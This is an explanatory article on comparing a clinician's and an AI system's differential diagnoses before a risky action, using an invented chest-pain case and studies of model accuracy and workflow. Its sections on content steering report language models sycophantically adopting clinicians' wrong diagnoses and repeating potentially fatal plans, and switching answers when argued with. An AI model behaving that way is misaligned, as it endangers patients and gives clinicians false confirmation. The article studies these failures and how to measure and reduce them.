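# Comparing a clinician's and an AI system's differential diagnosis before acting

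## What is being compared, and before which actions

A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. A clinician builds it from the history, the physical examination and any available test results, and revises it as more information arrives. Eventually the clinician has to act, for example by ordering a scan, starting a drug, referring the patient or sending the patient home. The working diagnosis is the condition the clinician is currently prepared to act on. The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) uses the term more broadly, for either a single condition or a list. The narrower sense is more useful when an action is close, because a clinician who is still considering several conditions must nevertheless decide whether to give a particular drug.

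Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a differential diagnosis from the same notes a clinician reads, so one patient can have two differentials before anyone has acted on either. Comparing them means finding where they differ and deciding whether the difference should change the next step. Most of what researchers know about the AI system's differentials comes from written cases, with a smaller amount from real patients' records.

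### An invented case of chest pain

The patient and numbers in this example are invented. A 58-year-old comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The clinician suspects an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden drop in blood flow to the heart muscle, such as a heart attack) and is about to order an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. Before the drug is ordered, the clinician and an AI system each estimate the probabilities of four explanations for the pain.

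| Possible cause | Clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 60% | 45% |
| Benign cause (a strained muscle, say, or acid reflux) | 34% | 30% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) | 5% | 20% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the lining of the body's main artery) | 1% | 5% |

Each column adds up to 100%, which assumes that every patient has exactly one of the four causes. But a patient can have more than one. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Diagnostic dilemmas in acute type A aortic dissection with acute myocardial infarction*, reported a fatal case in which a patient with a dissection first presented with a heart attack.

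Acute coronary syndrome tops both columns, so comparing only the top line would miss the differences below it. Anticoagulants are also a standard treatment for pulmonary embolism, so the fifteen-point gap on that line is not a reason to withhold them. The four-point gap on dissection might be, because in a dissection blood pushes through the tear into the wall of the aorta, and a drug that slows clotting may make bleeding or rupture worse. In *A Type A Aortic Dissection Mimicking an Acute Myocardial Infarction*, D’Aloia, Vizzardi and colleagues (2012) described a 54-year-old man whose apparent coronary syndrome turned out to be a dissection, and warned that heparin (a common anticoagulant) and other first-line coronary treatments may be catastrophic in such a patient.

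*Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians had misdiagnosed 562 of 1,663 aortic dissections (33.8%), most often as acute coronary syndrome. A wrong diagnosis delays the right treatment, and Zhou and Chen put the death rate of an untreated type A dissection, which involves the first part of the aorta, at 1% an hour.

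The harm done by the drugs themselves is less certain than the warnings suggest. *Use of Anti-Thrombotic Drugs and In-Hospital Mortality in Acute Aortic Dissection Patients* (Hori, Morikawa and colleagues, 2022) is a retrospective study of 685 people with dissections. Among those with type A, 14.3% of patients already taking drugs against clotting died in hospital, compared with 16.4% of the rest, and the difference was not significant. But the patients studied had all lived long enough to reach a university hospital, and already taking such a drug is different from receiving a fresh dose while nobody suspects the tear. It therefore seems about right to say that these drugs can be dangerous.

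### Probability, odds and likelihood ratios

The percentages in the table are probabilities. To see how a new finding ought to move one, it helps to turn it into odds, which divide the probability that the patient has the condition by the probability that the patient does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 20% is odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25 (one to four). The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a finding or test result multiplies the odds of a condition. It equals the share of people with the condition who have that finding or result, divided by the share of people without the condition who have it.

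Suppose 60% of people with some condition have a certain sign, and 10% of people without the condition have it too. The likelihood ratio of the sign is then 6. If a patient has a 20% chance of having the condition before we check for the sign, finding it raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. If the sign is absent, the likelihood ratio is 40% over 90%, or about 0.44, and the patient's probability drops to 10%. Counting patients gives the same answer for those with the sign. Of 100 such patients, 20 have the condition, and 12 of them have the sign. Of the 80 without the condition, 8 have the sign. So 12 of the 20 patients with the sign have the condition, or 60%.

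Odds are useful because they separate the starting probability from the weight of the evidence. Two assessors can agree that a sign multiplies the odds by 6 and still reach very different probabilities because one started at 5% and the other at 20%. They can also start at the same probability and then disagree because one gave the sign much more weight. A reader can't tell from the final percentages alone which of these happened.

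### The moment before the order

A clinician's and an AI system's lists of diagnoses could be compared at any point in a patient's visit, but early lists will disagree a good deal simply because both are based on little information. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, split 377 published teaching cases into the events through which the information came out, about eight per case. After the first event, the list from OpenAI's o3 model contained the right diagnosis in 27% of cases. By the fifth event, that figure had risen by 28 percentage points.

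The two differentials are best compared just before the clinician acts, when most of the findings that will inform the decision are in and the plan is still easy to change. Once a drug has been given, a comparison can only explain what went wrong. The planned action also helps focus the comparison. Two differentials for a complicated patient might differ in a dozen ways, and asking whether this person should get an anticoagulant now quickly shows which differences matter.

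Comparing the two differentials is as important before a discharge or referral as before giving a drug, though for slightly different reasons. A discharge ends observation, so a mistake can stay hidden until the patient comes back worse. A referral sends the patient to one specialty, which has its own tests and habits, and clinicians there tend to carry forward the diagnosis on the referral letter.

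### Three places where two assessments can part

The most obvious disagreements are about the diagnoses and their probabilities. A condition may be missing from one list, the order may differ, or the order may match while the probabilities differ, as is roughly the case for the 58-year-old.

Disagreement over a diagnosis rests on disagreement over the evidence. One assessor may have a finding that the other lacks, or both may have it and interpret it differently. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (2025) classified 928 wrong answers from seven language models, all since superseded, on hard written cases with gastrointestinal symptoms. Among the three stronger models, missing medical knowledge explained almost none of the errors. GPT-4o had ignored key clues in 72.9% of its wrong answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had misinterpreted them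 in 54.7%. This is mildly good news for anyone comparing two assessments, because a person can go back and check the clues.

The comparison also involves thresholds for action, the probabilities above which testing is better than leaving a condition alone, or treating is better than testing first. Two assessors can agree that the chance of dissection is 5% and still disagree about whether that is enough to justify a scan. Thresholds depend on the action's risks and burdens for this patient, and on the patient's preferences. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia who studies how doctors decide on treatment, gave an example in an essay that NDTV republished. Two 68-year-old men have the same slow-growing prostate cancer, and each can choose treatment or monitoring. One is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to wait, so he has treatment. The other has advanced heart failure,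 which threatens him sooner than the tumour does, and he chooses monitoring. Parsons regards both choices as right.

Agreement on the diagnosis is a weak guide to agreement on the plan. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested Doctorina, an AI system that patients consult directly, on 150 synthetic primary-care consultations in Polish. The study comes from the system's vendor, so its comparisons deserve some caution, though this result does not favor the product. The correctness of Doctorina's leading diagnosis correlated at only 0.24 with physicians' ratings of its proposed tests and at 0.14 with their ratings of its proposed treatment. In 23 cases the diagnosis was right but at least one part of the plan was rated below "good", and in 14 the diagnosis was wrong but both parts were rated good or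 excellent.

### What AI systems now do in diagnosis

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the most careful comparison with physicians so far. It tested OpenAI's o1 series, models that work through a problem at length before answering, on written cases and the records of real emergency patients.

The written cases included 143 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a long-running series in which an expert reasons aloud through a puzzling case whose diagnosis the hospital already knows. The differential from o1-preview, an early release of the model, included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them and ranked it first in 52%. The researchers also asked the model which test should come next in 136 of the cases, and two physicians judged its answer correct in 87.5%. Because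 the model might have memorised published cases, the researchers compared its accuracy on cases from before and after the end of its training data. Accuracy was 79.8% before and 73.5% after, a difference that chance could easily produce.

o1 and two attending physicians in internal medicine read the same text from the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Each produced up to five diagnoses at each of three points in the visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and in the great majority of cases they could not tell. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

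| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 led the better physician by nine patients at triage and two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the two points before admission.

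On a separate set of written cases, the researchers counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a clinician must at least consider, each list included at triage. The median share for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than the share for physicians or for the older GPT-4. This result bears directly on the chest-pain case, because a model can be better than physicians at naming the most likely condition without being detectably better at including the deadly ones.

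The o1 models date from late 2024, and newer systems have since taken similar tests. In the Doctorina study, the system's leading diagnosis matched the reference in 82.0% of the synthetic consultations, compared with 57.0% for eight physicians. Three general-purpose models from 2026 also did better than the physicians: Kimi K3 (78.7%), Claude Opus 5 (74.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (70.7%). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft paper, turned 304 of the *New England Journal* cases into encounters closer to a real consultation. The physician or AI system starts from a short abstract and must ask for each further finding, and the cost of tests counts towards the result. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, the company now claims that a tool simulating a panel of experts is more than twice as accurate as general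 physicians on complex cases.

In a *JAMA Network Open* study, 21 language models were relatively good at the final diagnosis but consistently weak at the differential, according to epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026). This conflicts with the o1 study, perhaps partly because of scoring. Brodeur and colleagues gave a list full marks if it included the right answer, whatever the other entries were. Those other entries, such as dissection at 5%, matter a lot in a comparison made before acting.

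### Why a better average does not settle one patient

Even if the AI system in the chest-pain case is the better diagnostician on average, going with its numbers and skipping the comparison may be a mistake.

The emergency totals don't show how often the physician was right when o1 was wrong. At triage, o1's list included the answer for 51 of the 76 patients, and the better physician had it for 42. The physician could have had the answer for all 25 patients that o1 missed, or for none of them. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made a related criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that the study doesn't analyze where or for whom the model fails. A clinician whose patient is elderly or has unusual symptoms cannot tell whether the average applies.

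Other studies do report results case by case, and they disagree about how much physicians add. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly diagnosed 13 of 40 written cases that most of the physicians in both groups got wrong. Before the physicians saw the model's answers, there was no case that most of them got right and the model got wrong. Deferring to the model would have been the better policy on that set. But *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), which drew on more than 2,000 written cases, found that mixed groups of physicians and models beat groups of either kind alone. That could hardly happen if the physicians made all the same errors as the models, plus others.

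An AI system can give different answers to the same case. When Nkansah and colleagues compared two runs of Doctorina on the same 150 cases, the leading diagnosis was right in one run and wrong in the other for 22 of them. Agreement between a clinician and an AI system can also mislead. All five AI systems in that study got the leading diagnosis wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those, so did every physician who saw the case.

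Prepared cases also make whoever reads them look more skilled than they are. Buckley and colleagues describe the journal's conferences as highly curated and dense with information, because their purpose is teaching. Their system, Dr. CaBot, also read 72 referral letters for patients whose illness earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose, and it named the right broad category of disease in 69%. On a subset of 26 letters that did not mention the eventual diagnosis, it did so in 38.5%. Some of its success seems to have come from picking out a diagnosis that a human had already written down.

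o1 had only text. A clinician at the bedside can see that the patient is grey and sweating, but may never type it. The sample of emergency patients was also narrow. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) report in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the preprint of the *Science* study, that they drew their cases at random from patients later admitted to general medicine or intensive care. Two physicians then read each full record, including follow-up visits, to determine the final diagnosis. The sample excluded patients whom the emergency department sent home, such as someone with chest pain, so the study can't show whether a second list would have stopped a bad discharge.

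## Obtaining two assessments that do not influence each other

Comparing two assessments is useful only if neither influenced the other. A clinician who has read the AI system's list can't easily work out what they would have listed alone, and a language model given the clinician's list tends to repeat parts of it. Either way, the two lists become more alike, and some of their agreement comes from this influence rather than from independent judgment.

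Hypothetical figures for the chest-pain patient illustrate the loss. Suppose the clinician is 60% sure of an acute coronary syndrome and learns only that the AI system also ranks it first. Among patients about whom this clinician is 60% sure, the system working alone ranks coronary syndrome first in 90% of those who have it and 30% of those who don't. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability from 60% to 82%. If the system has already read the clinician's opinion, the rates might be 98% and 90% instead. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.09, and the probability should rise only to 62%. In both situations, the clinician would see two lists with the same diagnosis on top.

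Keeping the assessments separate prevents the extra agreement that comes from one party reading the other's answer, but it does not make their errors independent. Both parties work from the same notes, and confusing notes can mislead both, as happened in seven of the 150 Doctorina cases.

### Commit, then reveal

The clinician and the AI system both finish their assessments before either sees the other's answer. They work from the same record. The clinician writes down an answer and can't change it afterwards, the AI system answers in a separate session that does not contain the clinician's answer, and then both answers appear together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used written cases to test a workflow with most of these features, and their results give some idea of the drawbacks.

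Both assessments have to start from the same record, so at an agreed moment the software copies the history, examination and test results, and the clinician and the AI system work from that copy. If a blood test for heart damage comes back a minute later and only the clinician sees it, a fifteen-point gap between the two assessments may be due only to that result. Copying takes seconds when the notes are already in an electronic system. It takes longer when the clinician has to type in what they saw at the bedside, such as the patient's grey and sweating face, and a hurried clinician will be tempted to leave those observations out.

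Clinical notes also contain opinions. A triage line such as "likely cardiac, for heparin" reveals the clinician's answer as clearly as the list would. Dr. CaBot's accuracy was much lower on the referral letters that did not mention the eventual diagnosis, so this kind of leak can matter a lot. The copy should therefore keep the findings and leave out impressions and planned orders. Some of the clinician's thinking will remain, because it influenced which questions the clinician asked. A clinician who suspects a heart attack asks whether the pain comes on with exertion but may never ask about tearing pain that spreads to the back, and editing the notes cannot supply the missing answer.

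Next, the clinician records their own assessment. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial wrote down three diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. In an emergency department, a much shorter record would do, such as the four probabilities from the chest-pain table and the words "anticoagulant now". The software should lock this record before any AI output appears. This protects the clinician's judgement from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It also guards against misremembering, because a clinician who has just read that dissection has a 5% probability may sincerely believe that they were already worried about it.

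Committing to a full written assessment before consulting the AI system seems to add a minute to a minute and a half per case. Physicians in the trial took 688 seconds per case on average when they answered first, and 631 seconds when they used the AI system from the start. That 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. The physicians were sitting at a screen with one written case, and committing may take longer on a ward with constant interruptions.

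The AI system answers in a separate session that contains the record and a request for the same form of answer, with no earlier chat and no stored memory of the clinician's views. This takes almost none of the clinician's time, since the model can run while the clinician writes. Running it several times takes little extra effort and is worth doing, because a diagnosis that appears in two of ten runs should be interpreted differently from one that appears in all ten.

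The last step is the synthesis view, a display that sets both assessments side by side, marks who proposed each diagnosis, and comments on agreements and disagreements. In Everett and colleagues' version, it was a table with one row for each candidate diagnosis. Each row showed whether the clinician, the AI system or both had proposed the diagnosis, and gave a short critique with the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then question the system about any of it. The critique covered the AI system's diagnoses as well as the physician's, which gave the physician evidence to check against the case.

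These labels are not enough for the chest-pain patient. All four rows would be labelled "both", and a busy reader might conclude there was nothing to discuss, although the AI system's probability for dissection is five times the clinician's. A synthesis view used just before acting should therefore also show each party's probabilities and planned next step. Everett and colleagues mention that future designs could add well-calibrated confidence, meaning stated probabilities that match how often the condition is present.

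The view should also show both original answers unedited, because the commentary can be wrong. One physician in the trial noticed that the system had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) in the vignette, below the usual cut-off of 100.4 °F. The system withdrew the claim when the physician objected, but a physician who read only the commentary would have had no reason to object.

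### How physicians scored

Everett and colleagues recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 still in training, for one-hour online sessions in the winter of 2024–25. The AI system was a version of GPT-4 customised only through written instructions. Each physician worked through up to six unpublished vignettes based on real patients, and the analysis covers 254 completed cases.

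The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two workflows. In the clinician-first group (43 physicians, 146 cases), physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google or UpToDate, a medical reference site. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the AI system, read its analysis and the synthesis, and revised or kept their answers. In the AI-first group (27 physicians, 108 cases), physicians pasted in the vignette at the start and could use the AI system's analysis while working out their own answers. The synthesis was optional for them. Physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each answer came from.

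The average score was 75% with ordinary resources, 82% after an AI second opinion and 85% with the AI system first. Chance could easily explain the three-point difference between the two AI workflows. But the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of about ten points, so it can't show that the order doesn't matter.

The order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers called clinically actionable decisions and which account for 4 of the 19 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This result is only suggestive, because it was one of several secondary measures and the interval nearly reaches zero. The groups scored almost the same on the findings for and against each diagnosis.

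In the clinician-first group, physicians had recorded their answers before reading the AI system's view. After they read it, the score for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases (36%), fell in 12 (8%) and stayed the same in 83. These counts add up to 147, one more than the group's total. Eight of the 52 increases were from zero to the full four points, and 11 of the 12 decreases were by one point. Fourteen of the 43 physicians typed nothing beyond the required input, but all 14 changed something after reading the output.

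Improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one and tended to be larger. The declines still matter because in those 12 cases the physician had a better answer before asking for help. A point lost on a vignette could mean a missed test for a real patient, and Everett and colleagues say that judging the safety of such a tool would require estimating how often declines happen and how badly they could hurt someone.

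### What the trial can't settle

The trial had no group that worked entirely without AI. The 75% comes from the clinician-first group's first answers, so the rise from 75% to 82% compares the same physicians before and after using AI. Some of that rise might have come from taking a second look at the case. Physicians who know they will get to revise may also put less effort into their first attempt. However, in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues that used the same vignettes, physicians with ordinary resources had a median score of 74%, so the 75% baseline doesn't look artificially low.

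The AI system's own score is 90% in the paper's abstract and 87% in its results. Both figures seem to describe the same 30 answers, five for each vignette. The discussion gives the median score as 89.5%, which rounds to 90%, and 87% is probably the mean. By either figure, physicians with the AI system did no better than the AI system alone.

The synthesis view was only partly tested. The model failed to produce it in 10% of clinician-first cases. Ordinary software could avoid this by building the table without relying on the model. Because AI-first physicians could ignore the synthesis, it is unclear how much of their 85% came from it and how much from reading a good answer early.

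A more serious problem here is that neither group had two independent assessments. AI-first physicians never committed to an answer of their own. Clinician-first physicians did, but then pasted their answers into the AI system along with the vignette. The system was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's, but the researcher running the sessions noticed from the transcripts that it didn't seem to be doing so.

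To check whether reading a physician's answers influenced the AI system's own, Everett and colleagues sampled 29 encounters from each group, covering the same two vignettes. They compared the system's output in both groups with the first answers of clinician-first physicians. The system had read those answers only in the clinician-first group, so any overlap in the AI-first group was coincidental. The system's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of the AI-first encounters (one of 29) and 48% of the clinician-first encounters (14 of 29). For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. The researchers devised this analysis only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample is small, but the gap for diagnoses is wide enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

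This makes the AI-first group's lead on actionable decisions harder to interpret. Its physicians read an analysis that nobody had influenced, while clinician-first physicians read one that partly reflected their own opinions. The AI-first group may have done better because seeing the AI system's answer early helps, or because it got a better second opinion. A trial that ran the model in a separate session could distinguish these explanations. Some of the physicians who broke the instructions came closest to this setup, because they pasted in only the vignette.

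### Content steering

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They call it content steering, which occurs when an AI system's output includes more of the clinician's diagnoses or plans than it would have produced alone. Content steering is related to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right. Everett and colleagues trace sycophancy to training in which people rate a model's answers, since raters may prefer answers that agree with them. A clinician can see when a model is agreeing, but content steering is harder to notice because the clinician's own ideas are presented as independent analysis.

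The two research teams overlap, so this is not an outside check on the trial. It is a much larger experiment, though. Lopez and colleagues used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between January 2024 and January 2026, and tested 21 variants of eight models. A variant here means a model at a particular setting for how much reasoning it does before answering. Each variant answered every case 20 times in each of three conditions:

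- The model got the case and nothing else.
- The model also got an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, which included the correct diagnosis.
- The model got a misleading list instead. The researchers had deleted the correct diagnosis and replaced the expert's next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might propose.

The instructions, taken from Everett and colleagues' trial, were for the model not to mimic the clinician, but they made little difference. The share of runs that matched at least three of the expert's diagnoses was 65.8% when models had only the case and 93.5% when they also had the expert's list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

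Expert input helped all 21 variants. On average, the correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often. But the correct diagnosis was on the expert's list, so a model could score by copying it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning.

Misleading input lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 variants. The effect ranged from no detectable loss for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without reasoning first, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the loss for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

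The most worrying result came when Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the unedited answers that physicians had written in the earlier trial. On one vignette, nine physicians had missed the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o included it in 90% of runs when working alone, but in only 2.2% (4 of 180) after reading those nine physicians' answers. On a second vignette the share fell from 100% to 77.5%, and on three others it stayed at 100%. The effect therefore depends heavily on the case. But a second opinion is most useful when the first one is wrong, and on the first vignette GPT-4o almost never supplied the diagnosis that the physicians had missed.

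Models also repeated dangerous plans. The misleading lists contained 246 next steps that physicians had rated for potential harm, from mild to death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps rated as potentially fatal in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. In the chest-pain case, where the patient's aorta is tearing, a clinician who types "start an anticoagulant" and then asks for a plan may get the same advice back, apparently from an independent source.

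These were difficult written cases with deliberately misleading lists, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so the size of the effect in a current model is uncertain. The effect varied among the models tested, which suggests that a hospital should measure it in the model it plans to use. A simple test is to run the same cases with and without a clinician's opinion attached.

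### When the clinician argues back

A separate session keeps the clinician's assessment from influencing the AI system's first answer. Once the two assessments are revealed, however, clinicians may want to discuss the disagreement with the system, and anything they type can influence its later answers.

Lopez and colleagues simulated such discussions. They started from runs in which the model's list contained the correct diagnosis, and asked the model to pick the most likely diagnosis from that list. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had picked wrongly, or for a plausible but wrong alternative if it had picked correctly. The table shows how often some of the models switched, and repeats the accuracy lost to misleading input, in percentage points. Llama is Meta's open model and Qwen3 is Alibaba's.

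| Model | Lost to misleading input | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 11.7 | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 10.4 | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 3.9 | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 1.7–4.4 | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |

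If a model switches its diagnosis almost every time it is challenged, the clinician learns nothing from the switch. GPT-4o switched in response to 78.5% of arguments even when they were for diagnoses that no expert would have listed. Models that rarely switch keep their wrong answers as well as their correct ones. A clinician can learn something from such a model's first answer but not much from debating it, and Lopez and colleagues recommend treating it as a distinct second opinion.

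Whether the clinician gives reasons also affects how often a model switches to the clinician's wrong diagnosis, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. GPT-5 without reasoning switched in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave supporting reasons and in 16.5% when the clinician only stated the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often with reasons (42.9%) than without them (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that reasons may give the model something to criticise, while a bare statement may be treated as authoritative, but they didn't test this explanation.

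This is a good reason to save the AI system's first answer before any discussion begins. If the model drops dissection after a clinician argues against it, anyone who reads the record later should be able to see that the model first gave it a 5% probability.

### Making a model harder to steer

Some software will always mix the clinician's opinion with the request, and this is also unavoidable in a discussion after the two assessments are revealed. Lopez and colleagues tried several countermeasures that don't require retraining the AI system.

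The researchers tested two prompt changes meant to limit the harm from misleading clinician input. One put a sentence before the clinician's input saying the clinician was not confident in it. The other was an instruction that described the user as inexperienced and prone to errors. They tested the changes separately and together on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three versions restored the accuracy that GPT-5 and Gemini had lost to misleading input. With Claude, the description of an inexperienced user removed the loss. The other two versions raised Claude's accuracy with misleading input from 67.3% to 73.0% and 73.6%, slightly above the 70.5% it had scored with the case alone. The gains from expert input remained.

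The same wording had a more mixed effect on dangerous plans. The share of moderately harmful steps that a model repeated in more than half its runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. For steps in the death category, it fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 had repeated 40.7% of those steps at least once, and one version of the wording raised that to 51.9%. Careful wording is worth using, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it to stop a fatal order.

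Lopez and colleagues also ran each model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs. Averaged over the 21 variants, this reduced the share of death-category steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, though GPT-4o still let through 29.6%. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps an expert had supplied. That loss seems acceptable when screening a list of proposed treatments. The filter would be a poor way to produce a list of diagnoses to consider, because a dangerous condition that comes up in only a few runs may be what the clinician needs to see.

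### Who should see whose answer first

The order in which the clinician and the AI system answer is separate from the order in which they see each other's answers. Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians who use an easily steered model get its differential before they type in any reasoning of their own. This prevents their reasoning from influencing the model's answer, which can stay hidden while they write their own differential.

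There is a real case for letting the clinician see the AI system's diagnosis straight away. AI-first physicians in the trial were somewhat quicker and did better on final diagnoses and next steps. If only average scores on written cases mattered, these results would give no reason to make clinicians commit first. They would also give little reason to involve clinicians at all, since the AI system alone scored about as well as either group.

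The argument for committing first is about individual patients, including those for whom the AI system is wrong or the clinician knows something missing from the record. If the chest-pain clinician starts from the AI system's column, their 1% estimate for dissection may become 4% before they write it down, and nobody will know that there were two views. That shift would be toward caution, but with a different patient the clinician might drop a correct suspicion that was missing from the AI system's list, again without anyone knowing. Everett and colleagues suspect that AI output is more persuasive when clinicians see it before forming a view, and they cite an earlier radiology study that found such an effect.

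A longer-term concern is how AI changes the clinician's role. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a shift from making decisions to reviewing an AI system's output, often with little insight into how the system reached it. Clinicians who regularly write their own differential before seeing the system's at least keep practising the diagnostic skill needed to review it.

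It therefore seems best for the clinician and the AI system to each finish a differential diagnosis before seeing the other's. Nobody in the trial did this, so it is an inference from how the separate parts of this arrangement worked in the trial.

### When independence is not worth its cost

The procedure is wasted when no plausible answer from the AI system would change the next step. If both assessments would lead to the same cheap blood test whatever the exact probabilities, the clinician should order it and compare assessments when the result is in.

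Urgency does not always justify skipping the full commitment. At the death rate of 1% an hour that Zhou and Chen give for an untreated type A dissection, an extra 57 to 92 seconds adds about 0.02 percentage points to the risk of death. Mistakenly giving an anticoagulant could do far more harm. Cardiac arrest is an exception because the delay itself can kill and the first actions are the same for most causes. Making the full commitment for 20 patients in a day would take a physician 19 to 31 minutes, so it makes sense to reserve the procedure for actions that are risky or hard to reverse.

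Keeping the two assessments independent can also prevent useful help while the clinician is still gathering information. An AI system that suggests a missing question during the consultation may improve the record, and the same suggestion is less useful after the patient has left. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with live AI help, compared with 62.3% without it. The study did not test a sealed second opinion at the end of the consultation, which might have done as well. A clinic could use both by having the AI system suggest questions but no diagnoses during the consultation, then having the clinician and the AI system separately commit to a differential diagnosis before the clinician places the order.

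Another way to save time is to show the AI system's answer only when the clinician is unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, proposed this in a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. His team had found no average gain in accuracy when 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays had help from an AI model, because the radiologists gave its output too little weight. The help was most useful when the radiologist was uncertain and the model was confident, and harmful when the model was uncertain.

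Such a rule still needs the clinician to form a view first, so it saves only the step of revealing the AI system's answer. It works badly when the clinician is confident but wrong. The chest-pain clinician is unsure about coronary syndrome, at 60%, but fairly sure that this isn't a dissection, at 1%. A rule based only on confidence about dissection would keep the AI system's 5% hidden. When time is short, it would be safer to have the clinician record a shorter assessment and still reveal both answers. One line is enough to preserve a separate view if it gives the working diagnosis and the condition the clinician would least like to have missed.

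## Measuring disagreement on diagnoses and their probabilities

Once the clinician and the AI system have each committed to a differential diagnosis, the clinician can compare the two lists by eye if they are short. A hospital that wants to flag large disagreements automatically, or to know how often they happen, needs a numerical measure of disagreement. To calculate one, software must first match the entries that refer to the same condition, and any matching error affects every later figure.

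### Matching the two lists

The chest-pain table avoids the matching problem because both parties filled in the same four rows. In free text, one list may contain "heart attack" and the other "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing. One list may also contain "pneumonia" and the other "Legionella pneumonia", a pneumonia caused by one kind of bacterium.

Synonyms are fairly easy to match, but researchers disagree on whether a specific diagnosis matches a more general one. *Second Opinion Matters* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to standardise lists of diagnoses, with instructions not to rename "iron deficiency anemia" as "anemia". *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, counts "pneumonia" and "community-acquired pneumonia" as the same answer. Lopez and colleagues were more lenient still, ignoring differences in severity, site and complications, so "endometritis" (an inflamed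 womb lining) matched a severe case with an abscess and sepsis.

A lenient rule for matching diagnoses is reasonable for scoring whether a model solved a case, but just before an action it can hide differences that affect treatment. If the rule ignored the site of an aortic dissection, it would count type A, which usually needs emergency surgery, as the same diagnosis as type B, which doctors often treat with drugs. Similarly, it might match "pneumonia" with "Legionella pneumonia", even though the penicillin-type antibiotics that many pneumonia patients receive don't work against Legionella.

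It therefore seems better to have a label between "same" and "different". *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that read medical images, grades each diagnosis as exact, acceptable or unmatched. For comparing two live assessments, "one includes the other" would be a more useful middle label. Suppose the clinician gives pneumonia 60%, while the AI system gives Legionella pneumonia 15% and all other pneumonias 45%. The AI system's figures add up to 60%, so the two agree about pneumonia. It is still unknown whether they agree about Legionella, so the software should ask the clinician instead of guessing.

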